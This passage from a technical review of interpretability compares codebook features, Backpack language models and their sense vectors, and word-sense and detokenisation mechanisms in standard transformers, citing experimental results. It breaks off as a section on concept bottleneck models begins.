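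The runs from random weights give some support for carry-over. On the state machine, they reached only 52.35% with the same training, so much of the fine-tuned model's success came from a solution that standard training had found. But this doesn't show which parts of that solution survived, or whether they resembled the codes.

Tamkin and colleagues conclude that computation in these networks "is or can be made sparse" along understandable features. Their evidence establishes that it can be made sparse, so the codebook may have selected or created the sparse version. If the standard model's computation is already sparse, the codebook reveals or relocates what that model does.

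To decide between these possibilities, one would have to use the codes to predict or steer the original model, which the researchers did not try. For prediction, one could run both models on the same text and train a probe on the original's activations to detect when a given code is active in the codebook model. Success would be weak evidence on its own, because the topic of a passage is easy to infer from its words. For steering, one could average the original's output at a head over the tokens where the football code is active, subtract the average over other tokens, and add the difference to that head's output while the original generates text. If the text then mentioned football more often than it did with a random vector of the same length, the original would have a usable direction for the topic in that head. Adding half or double the vector would help show whether the original represents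 the topic as on or off or by degree. Running the same test on a copy fine-tuned without codebooks would show what the extra training had changed.

### Fitting discrete codes to an unchanged model

Several newer methods avoid fine-tuning by fitting codes to a frozen model's activations. They no longer guarantee that the model itself computes with the codes, but their findings at least concern the original model's activations.

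Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, trained sparse autoencoders and transcoders on small open models and forced every feature's strength to be 0 or 1. Patching these binary versions into the model raised its loss more than patching in continuous ones. The average binary feature was easier to interpret, but some were active on more than half of all tokens and made no sense. No continuous feature in the layer they examined was active on more than 10% of tokens. When they weighted features by how often they were active, the continuous features were slightly easier to interpret. They suspect that information once carried by a feature's strength had moved into the very frequent features.

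This matters for codebooks because Tamkin and colleagues argue that on-off codes prevent information from being hidden in weak activations. But their one-layer model trained on stories also had a few codes that were active extremely often, and information could be hidden in those codes instead.

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, assigned each activation in a lower layer to a single code and trained a decoder to predict a higher layer's activations. They removed the direction of the most relevant code from the model's representation of a text and measured how much a probe's classification accuracy fell. It fell by 93% for movie reviews in RoBERTa but by only 1.6% for news topics in Llama-2-7B, where removing directions found by ordinary clustering lowered it by 4.7%. The decoder also receives the original activations,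 so the codes may not contain everything it uses.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise fits codes to a frozen model, to study how far ahead it plans. Other researchers are building codes into language models to improve performance. In *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026), the model averages the states of neighbouring tokens, turns each average into a combination of codes, and learns to predict the next combination. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) develops a similar design, but its predictions are weighted mixtures of codes, so they can vary continuously. If such designs become common, discrete codes will be part of some standard models.

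### Continuous features in standard models

Discrete codes may fit standard models poorly because those models store quantities that vary by degree. Days of the week are the best-studied example. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days in order around a circle. For prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", they changed only the day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation, so these models use the circle. GPT-2 solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, despite having the circle.

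Seven separate points can lie on a circle, so a circular arrangement doesn't have to be continuous. Engels and colleagues saw no points between neighbouring days in ordinary data. But with the phrases "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", the representation moved towards Sunday and Tuesday respectively, which they took as a sign that the circle represents continuous time.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested that reading in three standard models and found that the days behave more like seven discrete states. Most of their detailed results come from Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an early-layer activation around the circle at constant speed, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Clock times shifted the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring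 days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

The representation of weekdays, the best-known continuous feature, is therefore a fairly good candidate for codes. Seven codes could identify the day, and if their vectors lay on a circle, later layers could still do arithmetic with them. The codes would lose some information about certainty, though, because the representation moved 21–27% closer to the centre, along the line for one of the days, as prompts became evenly split between two days. Gupta and colleagues also caution that weekdays are already a discrete concept, so other features may be more continuous.

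The number of characters in a line of text is a clearer case of continuity. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines of fixed width. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Replacing only the part of the activation in those six dimensions with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line.

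The researchers also found ten sparse features that cover overlapping stretches of the curve, such as 35–55 and 45–65 characters. Two or three are active at a time, and their combined strengths indicate the count. If the features could only be on or off, the ten of them would distinguish at most 20 groups of counts. Gurnee and colleagues see the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same representation, but the features can describe it this precisely only because their strengths vary.

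A codebook could still approximate the curve by giving each short stretch its own code, and Tamkin and colleagues suggest that a network might represent continuous quantities this way. Probes of Haiku's early layers estimate the count with an error of about five characters, so a few dozen codes might be precise enough. Someone who found those codes in a codebook model could correctly guess that a standard model also tracks the count, but it would be a mistake to infer that the standard model sorts lines into a few dozen separate lengths.

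## Backpack language models and their sense vectors

Unlike a codebook, which restricts the states inside a transformer, a Backpack restricts only the last step, where the model turns what it has computed into a prediction. *Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) gives every word in the vocabulary several fixed vectors, called sense vectors. Each prediction must be a weighted sum of the sense vectors of the words so far. A transformer still processes the text, but it can affect the prediction only by setting the weights.

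### How a Backpack predicts the next word

The "words" here are tokens. Each word *x* has an embedding *eₓ*, and a small feed-forward network FF expands it into *k* sense vectors (usually 16):

*C*(*x*) = FF(*eₓ*)

Context plays no part in this step, so after training one can compute all the sense vectors once and store them.

Meanwhile, an ordinary transformer reads the text and produces a state at each position. A final layer compares these states through queries and keys, as an attention head does, with separate query and key matrices for each sense number *s*. Softmax turns the results into a weight *α*(*s*, *j*) for sense *s* of the *j*th word. The output vector and the logit of a possible next word *w* are then

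*o* = Σⱼ Σₛ *α*(*s*, *j*) · *C*(*xⱼ*)ₛ

logit of *w* = *e*(*w*) · *o*

where *e*(*w*) is the embedding of *w*. The weights are never negative, and for each sense number they sum to one over the words so far. The network therefore can't switch sense 10 off. It can only move the weight to a word whose tenth sense vector makes little difference to the current prediction.

A single attention layer applied directly to word embeddings has the same form as a Backpack, with each head's output for a word serving as a sense vector, but a deep transformer doesn't because its later layers work on vectors that already combine information from several words.

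### What the weighted sum guarantees

Taking the dot product of a sense vector with every word's embedding gives each possible next word a fixed score. In the trained model, sense 10 of "nurse" gives "he" a score of −11.39 and "She" +11.62. If we ignore the capital letter, this sense changes the log-odds of "he" against "she" by its weight times −23.01.

| Weight on sense 10 of "nurse" | Change in log-odds of "he" against "she" | Odds multiplied by |
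|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | −1.15 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | −4.60 | 0.01 |

If the rest of the sentence makes "he" twice as likely as "she", a weight of 0.05 on this sense lowers the odds of "he" against "she" from 2 to about 0.63, so "she" becomes more likely.

Context can change the size of this effect but never its direction, and the same is true for any sense and any pair of possible next words. Contributions also add up exactly, because no normalisation comes between the sum and the logits. Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026) tested this on their own Backpacks in *Differential Backpack Language Models*. At 300 positions, they removed the ten largest contributions to the correct word's logit one at a time, and each removal changed the logit by the predicted amount.

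The guarantee covers the odds between two words but not the probability of a single word. For example, a sense that raises the logit of "she" by 1 and the logit of "the" by 5 can make "she" less probable.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the weights. In the earlier example of choosing a singular or plural verb, one could list exactly how much each sense of each word favoured "are" over "is". But the transformer that sets the weights has to find the subject, and explaining how it does so requires the same tools as explaining a standard transformer. Hewitt and colleagues make a similar point about negation, which the weighting network would have to detect and handle through the weights.

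Hewitt and colleagues note that, with enough linearly independent sense vectors, the weighting network could in principle use them as an arbitrary basis, regardless of what the senses mean. Their largest model has 768 dimensions and 16 senses per word, so 48 different words could supply enough vectors, although the weights cannot be negative, which limits the possible sums.

### The cost in prediction

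Hewitt and colleagues trained Backpacks of three sizes on web text and compared each with a standard transformer identical to its weighting network. The Backpacks are larger because of their sense vectors, and they take about 1.4 times as long to run. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from distant context, and BLiMP tests whether it assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a similar ungrammatical one.

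| Parameters (Backpack / transformer) | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40M / 30M | 31.5 / 34.4 | 24.7% / 21.3% | 75.6% / 77.8% |
| 100M / 70M | 23.5 / 24.5 | 31.6% / 29.7% | 76.2% / 80.4% |
| 170M / 124M | 20.1 / 20.2 | 37.5% / 34.9% | 76.3% / 81.9% |

The largest Backpack and transformer have almost the same loss, but the Backpack scores 5.6 points worse on grammar and 2.6 points better on LAMBADA. An argument from one model to the other depends on the two behaving alike (premise 2), so these differences weaken it, most of all for grammatical mechanisms. The Backpack's grammar score barely improves with size, while the transformer's rises by four points. Hewitt and colleagues call the mixed results curious but do not explain them. They trained only one model of each kind at the largest size, so some of the difference may be chance.

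The Backpack does worse than a transformer with the same number of parameters. Skianis and colleagues measured a perplexity of 24.60 for the Backpack and 21.09 for the transformer on Wikipedia text at 70 million parameters, and 20.48 and 18.02 on web text at 350 million. Most of the gap comes from depth, because the sense vectors take up parameters that the transformer can use for extra layers. In the smaller comparison, a transformer with only as many layers as the Backpack's weighting network had a perplexity of 23.38.

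A Backpack needs several senses per word to predict well. With a single sense, a word contributes the same list of scores in every context. In shorter training runs with the middle-sized model, Hewitt and colleagues found that perplexity fell from 38.6 with 1 sense to 29.3 with 4, 26.0 with 16 and 24.1 with 64. Extra parameters are unlikely to explain the improvement from 1 to 16 senses, since they raised the total only from 74.3 to 80.5 million.

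### What the senses encode

To interpret a sense, Hewitt and colleagues looked at its highest-scoring words. They found that the same sense number often plays a similar role for many words.

| Sense | Role | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | What comes next | "interest" → "rate"; "pizza" → "cutter" |
| 7 | Associations of proper nouns | "Apple" → "iCloud", "Siri"; "Messi" → "Argentina", "Barcelona" |
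| 12 | Related words | "tasty" → "delicious"; "quickly" → "fast" |
| 14 | Objects of verbs and modifiers of nouns | "build" → "bridges", "wall"; "appreciate" → "nuance" |

These vectors also do well on tests of word similarity. Hewitt and colleagues describe them as encoding "predictive utility", meaning the different ways a word helps to predict other words. They are not dictionary senses, which would separate a river bank from a savings bank.

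The same sense can play different roles for different words. Sense 10 carries gender stereotypes for many professions, but for "science" its top words are forms of "settled", and for "quickly" they are fragments such as "tering" and "Bers". Some senses are easier to interpret from their lowest-scoring words. Sense 13 of "quickly" strongly lowers the scores of "quickly", "quick", "soon" and "fast", which would discourage repetition. Hewitt and colleagues say that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable, and that they believe no architecture is. A Backpack gives exact guarantees about how senses act on the output, but the usefulness of those guarantees depends on how well the senses have specialised.

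### Changing behaviour through senses

The gender experiment used prompts about stereotypically gendered professions, such as "My CEO said that". For each prompt, Hewitt and colleagues divided the higher of the model's probabilities for "he" and "she" by the lower. They then averaged these ratios, so an unbiased model would score 1. The Backpack scored 4.34. Removing sense 10 from the profession word lowered the score to 2.88, and removing the best fraction of it for each profession, chosen using separate prompts, lowered the score to 2.16. The remaining bias must come from other senses or other words.

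Removing a gender direction from the profession's embedding lowered the matched transformer's score only from 7.02 to 6.72. This is a weak comparison because the transformer's later layers can transform an edited input embedding in any way, whereas the Backpack edit acts directly on the output.

They also edited the model's association between the MacBook and Apple. From each sense vector of "MacBook", they removed the component along the embedding of "Apple" and added a corresponding amount of "HP". The model then continued a sentence about the MacBook with "HP has continued with its Linux-based computing strategy". They gave a few sample texts but no success rate, so this shows that such an edit can work but not how reliably.

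Steering by topic has been measured better. Hewitt and colleagues increased the weights of senses related to one of 17 topics, and the share of texts on that topic rose from 7.4% to 35.3%. A score for resemblance to human text fell from 0.92 to 0.83. A slower method applied to the transformer reached 37.7%, but the resemblance score fell further, from 0.95 to 0.41.

*Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) automates the choice of which sense vectors to edit. Given one simple sentence, such as a statement of a country's capital, the method selects about ten of the model's 800,000 sense vectors that have unusually high weight in that sentence and trains only those. The paper then tests whether the model gets the fact right in more complicated text. When the model's general loss was allowed to rise by at most 0.001%, the method increased the average success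 rate over six tasks by 4.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for training all the weights. When larger increases in loss were allowed, the edits also had some effect on cases where they should not apply.

They also added the resulting change in the Backpack's logits to those of GPT-J, a standard transformer 35 times as large. Under the same limit, this raised GPT-J's success rate by 4.1 points, compared with 1.0 points for the best method of fine-tuning GPT-J. But adding the logit change is not carry-over in this report's sense, because it changes GPT-J's output and not its internal computation.

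### Chinese and larger Backpacks

*Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (Sun and Hewitt, 2023) describes Backpacks trained on Chinese text split into single characters, so that most words span several tokens. As in English, the Backpack's advantage shrank with size. The smaller Backpack had a lower perplexity than its transformer (16.25 against 16.66), but the larger one had a higher perplexity (9.18 against 8.87) despite having more parameters (134 million against 104 million). Training was also less stable, which Sun and Hewitt attribute to the lack of normalisation after the weighted sum.

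Gender was harder to locate in this model. Removing sense 15 from one character of the word for "soldier" lowered the bias ratio from 58.13 to 21.34. Reducing sense 3 also worked well for "police", but did not generalise to other words. Sun and Hewitt suspect that gender information is spread over several senses, perhaps because the model is small and its training was short.

They also studied an idiom about drawing legs on a snake, which describes a needless addition that spoils something. The model correctly predicted the last character, "leg", from the first three, but no single sense had an unusually high score for it. Instead, many small contributions added up to the right answer. In such a case, one can list every contribution exactly and still have no short explanation, and a list of each sense's top words would miss the effect.

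The largest Backpacks so far appear to be in *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (Cruz, Adelani and Aji, 2026), where the biggest weighting network is a GPT-2 with 762 million parameters. Cruz and colleagues adapted English Backpacks to other languages and tested how much prediction depends on mixing senses. In a smaller model adapted to Indonesian, the loss was 2.88 with the learned weights, 8.58 when they kept only the strongest sense of each word, and 10.10 when they weighted all senses equally. Giving every token the same probability would produce a loss of about 10.8. Results for three other languages were similar. The model therefore doesn't pick one meaning per word, and Cruz and colleagues describe senses as continuous representations, not discrete categories.

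Extensions can also break the guarantee. *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* (Afzali, Velae et al., 2025) fine-tuned the 170M Backpack to rank search results. Halving the weights of its two most gender-sensitive senses reduced a measure of gender bias in the top ten results from 0.064 to 0.053, with a small loss of ranking quality. But the model passes the weighted sum of senses through an MLP before computing the ranking score, so a sense is no longer guaranteed to push the score in the same direction every time.

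### Learned from language or forced by the form?

The training objective doesn't require a Backpack to put related words in sense 12. Hewitt and colleagues (2023) reason that senses should at least become linearly independent, since a redundant sense is equivalent to having fewer senses, which raises perplexity. They suggest two possible causes for the senses' coherent roles.

Hewitt and colleagues used one feed-forward network to compute the sense vectors for all words, which saves parameters. The network has 46 million, while separate vectors would need about 620 million. Because similar words have similar embeddings, the network tends to give them similar vectors at each sense number. This could be one reason the gender stereotype is in sense 10 for so many professions.

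The other is the weighting network, which may learn to treat senses with similar roles alike. If the weights for sense 3 usually favour the latest word, for example, training will push every word's third vector towards predicting what comes directly after it.

Both explanations concern how the architecture organises information, but the information itself, such as the link between "Apple" and "iCloud", has to come from the training text. The Chinese model provides some evidence that the senses' main roles also come from the text. One of its senses completes two-character words, much as sense 3 does for English phrases, and another encodes related meanings. However, the two models share a design, so these similarities could come from the architecture instead.

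Skianis and colleagues kept the data the same but replaced each set of weights with the difference between two softmax outputs, so that the model could subtract a sense as well as add it, depending on context. In the ordinary Backpack, the two senses most specific to "rock" each mixed geology with music. In the new model, one sense covered canyons and another covered punk and pop. For "bank", moving from a river context to a financial one changed the weight on the river sense from −0.10 to −0.50 in the new model, compared with 0.07 to 0.06 in the ordinary one.

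How a word's meaning is divided among its senses therefore depends partly on the rule for combining them, although the evidence comes from only two selected words. The rule also shapes the model as a whole. Setting the negative weights to zero in a trained model raised its perplexity from 23.5 to 350, but a model trained without negative weights had a perplexity only about one point higher, so the senses and weights had evidently adapted to each other during training.

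Retraining the original Backpack from several random starts, with and without the shared feed-forward network, would help separate these influences. If the roles recurred without the shared network but their sense numbers varied from word to word, the network would explain the numbering but not the roles.

A standard transformer doesn't readily fit the Backpack form. In *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, Cruz and Aji (2026) tried to convert SmolLM2, a standard transformer with 360 million parameters, and its perplexity rose from 25.1 to between 196 and 357, depending on the method. They note that 32 directions, one for each sense number, capture only 84.9% of the variation in the model's final states, and that capturing 99% takes 697. This comparison understates what a Backpack can do, because every word in the text has its own 32 vectors, and Cruz and Aji acknowledge that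 their argument doesn't prove conversion impossible. When they left the model intact and added a weighted sum of senses to its final state, perplexity stayed at 25.09. But most of the prediction can then bypass the senses, so finding a readable sense in the added part doesn't show that the original model computes with it.

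## Word meaning in standard transformers compared with sense vectors

Even though SmolLM2 doesn't fit the Backpack form, standard transformers might still handle word meaning in a similar way. The Backpack picture combines three claims, and a transformer could satisfy some of them without the others:

- A model stores a word's meaning as several separable parts.
- Each part pushes the output in the same direction in every context.
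- Context only sets how much each part counts.

### One attention layer is a Backpack

A network with a single layer of attention satisfies all three claims. Head *s* of such a network multiplies each word's embedding *e*(*x*) by its value matrix *Vₛ* and its output matrix *Oₛ*. The result depends only on the word, so one can treat it as a stored sense vector:

*C*(*x*)ₛ = *OₛVₛ* *e*(*x*)

Attention then takes a weighted sum of these vectors, which is the Backpack formula with one sense per head, as Hewitt and colleagues point out. The residual stream also adds the current word's own embedding, which amounts to one more sense with a weight of 1 on that word and 0 on all others. Models that add a position vector to the embedding depart slightly from the formula because each sense also depends on the word's position.

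The form still holds with more attention layers. Suppose a head in the first layer moves information from word *j* to a later position with weight 0.5, and a head in the second layer moves it from there to another position with weight 0.4. Word *j* then contributes a fixed vector, its embedding multiplied by both heads' matrices, with weight 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. But each word needs a separate sense for every route through the heads. Two layers of 12 heads have 13² = 169 routes (including those that skip a layer), and twelve such layers have about 23 trillion, so the description soon becomes useless in practice.

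The MLPs in a standard transformer can add vectors that don't belong to any single word. For example, a neuron could compute ReLU(*k* + *b* − 1), where *k* is 1 if the state contains information about "kick" and 0 otherwise, and *b* is the same for "bucket". The neuron outputs 0 for either word alone and 1 for both together, and its outgoing vector could raise the score of "died". A Backpack can make the same prediction only if the words in the text already have sense vectors that add up to it.

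Like a sense vector, a ReLU neuron in the last MLP favours the same words over the same others in every context, because its outgoing vector is fixed and its activation is never negative. Neurons in earlier layers also act through later layers, and those indirect effects can change with context.

### Do the vectors of ambiguous words split into parts?

The clearest theory of separable parts is older than the transformer. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied methods such as word2vec and GloVe, which give each word a single vector regardless of context. Under a simple model of how text arises, they proved that an ambiguous word's vector is approximately a weighted average of the vectors its senses would have had as separate words:

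*v*(tie) ≈ *α₁* · *v*(tie as clothing) + *α₂* · *v*(tie as a drawn match) + …

A sense's weight in the average is the share of the word's uses that have that sense. A test of this used artificial ambiguous words, made by merging pairs of unrelated words, and compared their newly trained vectors with the predicted averages. The cosine similarity was about 0.9 with ten merged pairs and still above 0.7 with 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary.

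The formula doesn't determine the parts, because any vector is a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues therefore looked for about 2,000 shared vectors, so that they could build each word's vector from at most five of them. The parts of "tie" lay near "trousers", "season", "scoreline", "wires" and "operatic", the last apparently by mistake.

A transformer's embedding matrix also has one vector per token, so it may well contain sums like these. But the weights in such a sum reflect how common each sense is, and later layers still have to pick out the sense that fits the sentence.

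Studies of BERT show that standard transformers separate word senses to some extent. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) averaged BERT's vectors for each labelled sense of a word and assigned new uses to the nearest average. This classifier scored 71.1, compared with 64.8 for always choosing the most common sense, and its accuracy rose from layer to layer. *Does BERT Make Any Sense?* (2019) looked at six senses of "bank" and found that some formed clearly separate clusters in BERT, but hardly any did in Flair, an older model.

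Related senses separate less cleanly. *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021) reports that clustering worked well for words that can mean an animal or its meat, but consistently failed for words that can mean a container or its contents. For "newspaper", the organisation and the physical object fell into different clusters, while uses referring to the information in it were split between the two. Clusters are limited evidence that a word's vector has separable parts, because a model could move the whole vector to a new place for each sense without building it from reusable pieces.

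Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for such pieces directly. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) trained them on GPT-2 small and tested them on 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, which has the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the other half. In a sentence about astronauts, the most active feature for "space" raised the scores of "flight" and "gravity". In a sentence about the space between someone's teeth, a different feature was most active, and it raised the scores of "Layout" and "vacated".

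Other examples are less convincing. When "ball" meant a dance, the top feature favoured "oons", "istics" and "park", which complete "balloons", "ballistics" and "ballpark". This feature seems to help predict the next fragment of a word, as sense 3 does in the Backpack, rather than represent dances.

Minegishi and colleagues also found that different meanings of a word more often had different top features from about the sixth layer on. Within the fourth layer, this happened most often in the attention output. But features that respond at random would score highest on this measure. The attention output did worse than the MLP output and the residual stream on a measure that also rewards having the same top feature for the same meaning, so it is unclear how much attention separates the meanings.

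### Word similarity

Hewitt and colleagues compared how well vectors from a Backpack and from standard models agree with people's ratings of word similarity, using rank correlation on several sets of rated word pairs. SimLex-999 tests similarity, SimVerb-3500 tests similarity between verbs, and WS353, as used here, tests relatedness.

| Vectors | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 | WS353 |
|---|---|---|---|
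| word2vec | 0.442 | 0.367 | 0.684 |
| Matched transformer (124M), embeddings | 0.478 | 0.363 | 0.681 |
| GPT-J-6B, embeddings | 0.492 | 0.374 | 0.673 |
| GPT-2 (1.5B), embeddings | 0.523 | 0.418 | 0.706 |
| Backpack (170M), sense 12 | 0.522 | 0.471 | 0.749 |
| Backpack (170M), sense 14 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.655 |
| Backpack (170M), lowest similarity over all senses | 0.540 | 0.471 | 0.607 |
| Specialised method, several vectors per word from BERT | 0.605 | 0.528 | 0.807 |

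Sense 12 beats the embeddings of the matched transformer and of GPT-J-6B on all three sets. But the comparison is uneven, because sense vectors are the output of a feed-forward network, while a transformer's embeddings have not yet passed through any of its layers. The transformer's early layers may add the same information. The best scores in the table come from vectors derived from BERT's internal states, so standard transformers can contain more information about word similarity than their embeddings do.

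The Backpack's advantage is that one can look this information up. One could test whether the matched transformer has it too by running each word alone through the first layer or two and scoring the resulting vectors.

### Building words from fragments

The role of the early layers is clearest in words that span several tokens. Llama 2 splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. A Backpack has to add up the fixed senses of these four fragments, whereas standard transformers seem to build a representation of the whole word at the word's last token, a process called detokenisation.

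In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on two Llama models to recover nearby tokens from a hidden state. At the last token of multi-token words and names, the probes' accuracy on both the current token and the ones before it fell quickly in the early layers, which did not happen at other tokens. The information might still exist in a form that linear probes can't recover, but the result differs from a Backpack, where every fragment keeps adding its own senses to the output.

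Erasure is only a rough sign that a model treats a sequence as a unit. When Feucht and colleagues used it to list the units in Wikipedia text, 45% of the sequences they recovered from Llama-2-7B were multi-token words or names, compared with only 5% from Llama-3-8B.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether language models combine a word's fragments into a representation of the whole word. They artificially split words that have their own token in Llama-2-7B ("cats" into "ca" and "ts") and compared the state at the last fragment with every embedding in the vocabulary. In the middle layers, the nearest embedding was that of the original word up to about 80% of the time. For words without their own token, they inserted the last fragment's state into a prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. The model repeated up to 64% of these words when the states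 came from a single layer, but it failed on 23% whichever layer was used.

The MLPs appear to supply the representation of the whole word. When Kaplan and colleagues removed the few MLP outputs that resembled the whole word, the recovery rate fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number at random had little effect. Given a country name split into several tokens, the model named the right capital 88% of the time with nothing removed, 74% after random removals and 41% after targeted ones.

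Kaplan and colleagues describe this as looking words up in an inner lexicon. If they are right, a modified version of the Backpack picture could hold. The model would still store vectors and use context to select among them, but the vectors would belong to whole words and be stored in the MLPs.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, found that Llama-2-7B reconstructs "poor" well from "po" and "or", but reconstructs "error" badly from "err" and "or". When they copied the second layer's attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run, the final state moved 53% of the way to the one for "poor".

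They then used pairs that share their first fragment, such as "folder" and "food" split after "fo", so attention has almost the same information to pass on in both words. Copying attention's output closed 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP's output closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention sends a small signal about the earlier fragment, which the MLP combines with the last one. They found both steps in all twelve models they tested. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) detects aspects of the process from a model's weights alone.

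When "poor" is split into "po" and "or", the MLP's output depends on both fragments together, so no weighted sum of fixed vectors for the two fragments can describe it. For split words, this is good evidence against the claim that context only sets weights.

Busigin and Pinter also argue that the MLP composes the word continuously rather than looking it up. When they scaled the MLP's output from zero to normal size, similarity to the whole word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. But scaling the output would have a smooth effect even if the MLP had looked the vector up. Scaling the attention signal before it enters the MLP would be a better test.

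The findings on split words may not apply to ordinary single-token words. In pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", copying the same attention output closed only 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words. The Backpack picture is more plausible here, because the model doesn't first have to assemble the word.

### Ambiguous words and idioms

Even for a whole word, its parts may not push the output in a constant direction, because later layers can transform them.

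How a model uses context also depends on more than meaning. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière (2025) studied two Pythia models, with 14 million and 410 million parameters, and identified attention heads whose attention to disambiguating words tracked the models' ability to tell senses apart during training. Ablating these heads impaired that ability, particularly in the smaller model. Some of the heads were highly sensitive to the disambiguating word's position and part of speech.

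*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) tracked the internal states of ambiguous words through GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. The states for two uses of a word differed most in the middle layers and then became more alike, while the predictions differed most in the final layers. This suggests that later layers transform the distinction between senses before it reaches the output. Swapping late-layer states between sentences also changed the predictions, but in the last layer a change is almost guaranteed, because the model computes its prediction from that layer's state.

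Two of the experiment's sentences, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", are identical up to "bank", so a left-to-right model has exactly the same state at "bank" in both. The pair "grizzly bear" and "couldn't bear" avoids this problem, but the two uses of "bear" also differ in part of speech.

The "bank" example gives one reason to expect separable parts in standard transformers. The model can't change its state at "bank" after reading "fishing", so later positions must be able to read either meaning from that state. A Backpack handles this by reweighting the senses of "bank" at every later position.

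Idioms are harder, because the figurative meaning of "kick the bucket" doesn't come from the usual meanings of its words. In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.2 1B unfinished sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". The continuation "old" fits the figurative meaning and "angry" fits the literal one. They scored each reading by the total probability of 20 typical continuations.

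Replacing the second layer's attention output at the idiom with its average lowered the figurative score by 0.30 and raised the literal score by 0.16. Early MLPs had similar effects, while later layers had little effect at these tokens. Oh and colleagues conclude that the early layers retrieve the figurative meaning and suppress the literal one.

Copying the activations of these components from the idiom into a literal paraphrase about kicking a container raised the figurative score by 0.17 on average, whereas copying random components did almost nothing. The effect varied greatly from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of 0.49, whereas a component with a constant effect would push in the same direction every time.

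Both the literal and figurative meanings remain available after the early layers. The state at "because" comes to resemble the figurative meaning more and passes it on, while a separate route carries the literal meaning more directly to the prediction. A Backpack has no route like the one through "because", since a word's senses go straight into the output.

### Adding a Backpack's edits to GPT-J

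The closest thing to a transfer test between a Backpack and a standard transformer is the experiment in which Hewitt and colleagues added the effect of their sense edits to GPT-J's output. For every possible next token, the new score is

log *p*(GPT-J) + *β* · [log *p*(edited Backpack) − log *p*(original Backpack)]

and the scores are then rescaled into probabilities. The factor *β* is as close to 1 as the limit on GPT-J's general loss allows.

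Suppose GPT-J gives the right capital a probability of 5%, and the edit raises the capital's log-probability by 2 relative to every other token. With *β* = 1, the capital's odds grow by a factor of *e*² ≈ 7.4 and its probability rises to 28%. This edit would count as a success, since the threshold for capitals was 20%.

The table shows the average gain in success rate across six tasks, in percentage points. GPT-J started at 40.2%. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training only a small addition to some of its weight matrices.

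| Allowed rise in general loss | Fine-tuning all of GPT-J | LoRA on GPT-J | GPT-J plus the Backpack's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11.5 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| 0.01% | 2.3 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| 0.001% | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The Backpack's change outperforms the alternatives only under the strictest limit, and nearly half of that gain comes from a single task, choosing the right form of rare verbs. The result is still useful in practice because one can edit a small, easily changed model and apply the correction to a large one.

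It also shows that the two models' predictions are compatible. The edited senses tend to receive weight in contexts where the correction is appropriate, and the correction still helps when added to GPT-J's output.

But this isn't evidence of shared internal mechanisms, because any other model with the same tokens could supply the correction, whatever its internal workings. Earlier work used the same formula to apply the effects of fine-tuning a small model to a larger one.

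One of the edits suggests a difference in mechanism. The method changed senses of the fragment "aur" to teach the Backpack that the capital of Nauru is Yaren. The detokenisation studies suggest that a standard transformer would more likely connect the capital to a representation of the whole name, built at the name's last token. One could test this in GPT-J by copying the state at that token into a sentence about another country and checking whether the model predicts "Yaren".

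## Concept bottlenecks: features named in advance

The builders of a concept bottleneck model choose what its features mean before training it, whereas Hewitt and colleagues had to work out what a Backpack's senses meant afterward. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained image models that first predict named concepts, such as whether a knee x-ray shows bone spurs, and then compute their answer from those predictions alone.

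### From input to concepts to answer

The model has two parts, *g* and *f*:

*ĉ* = *g*(*x*)

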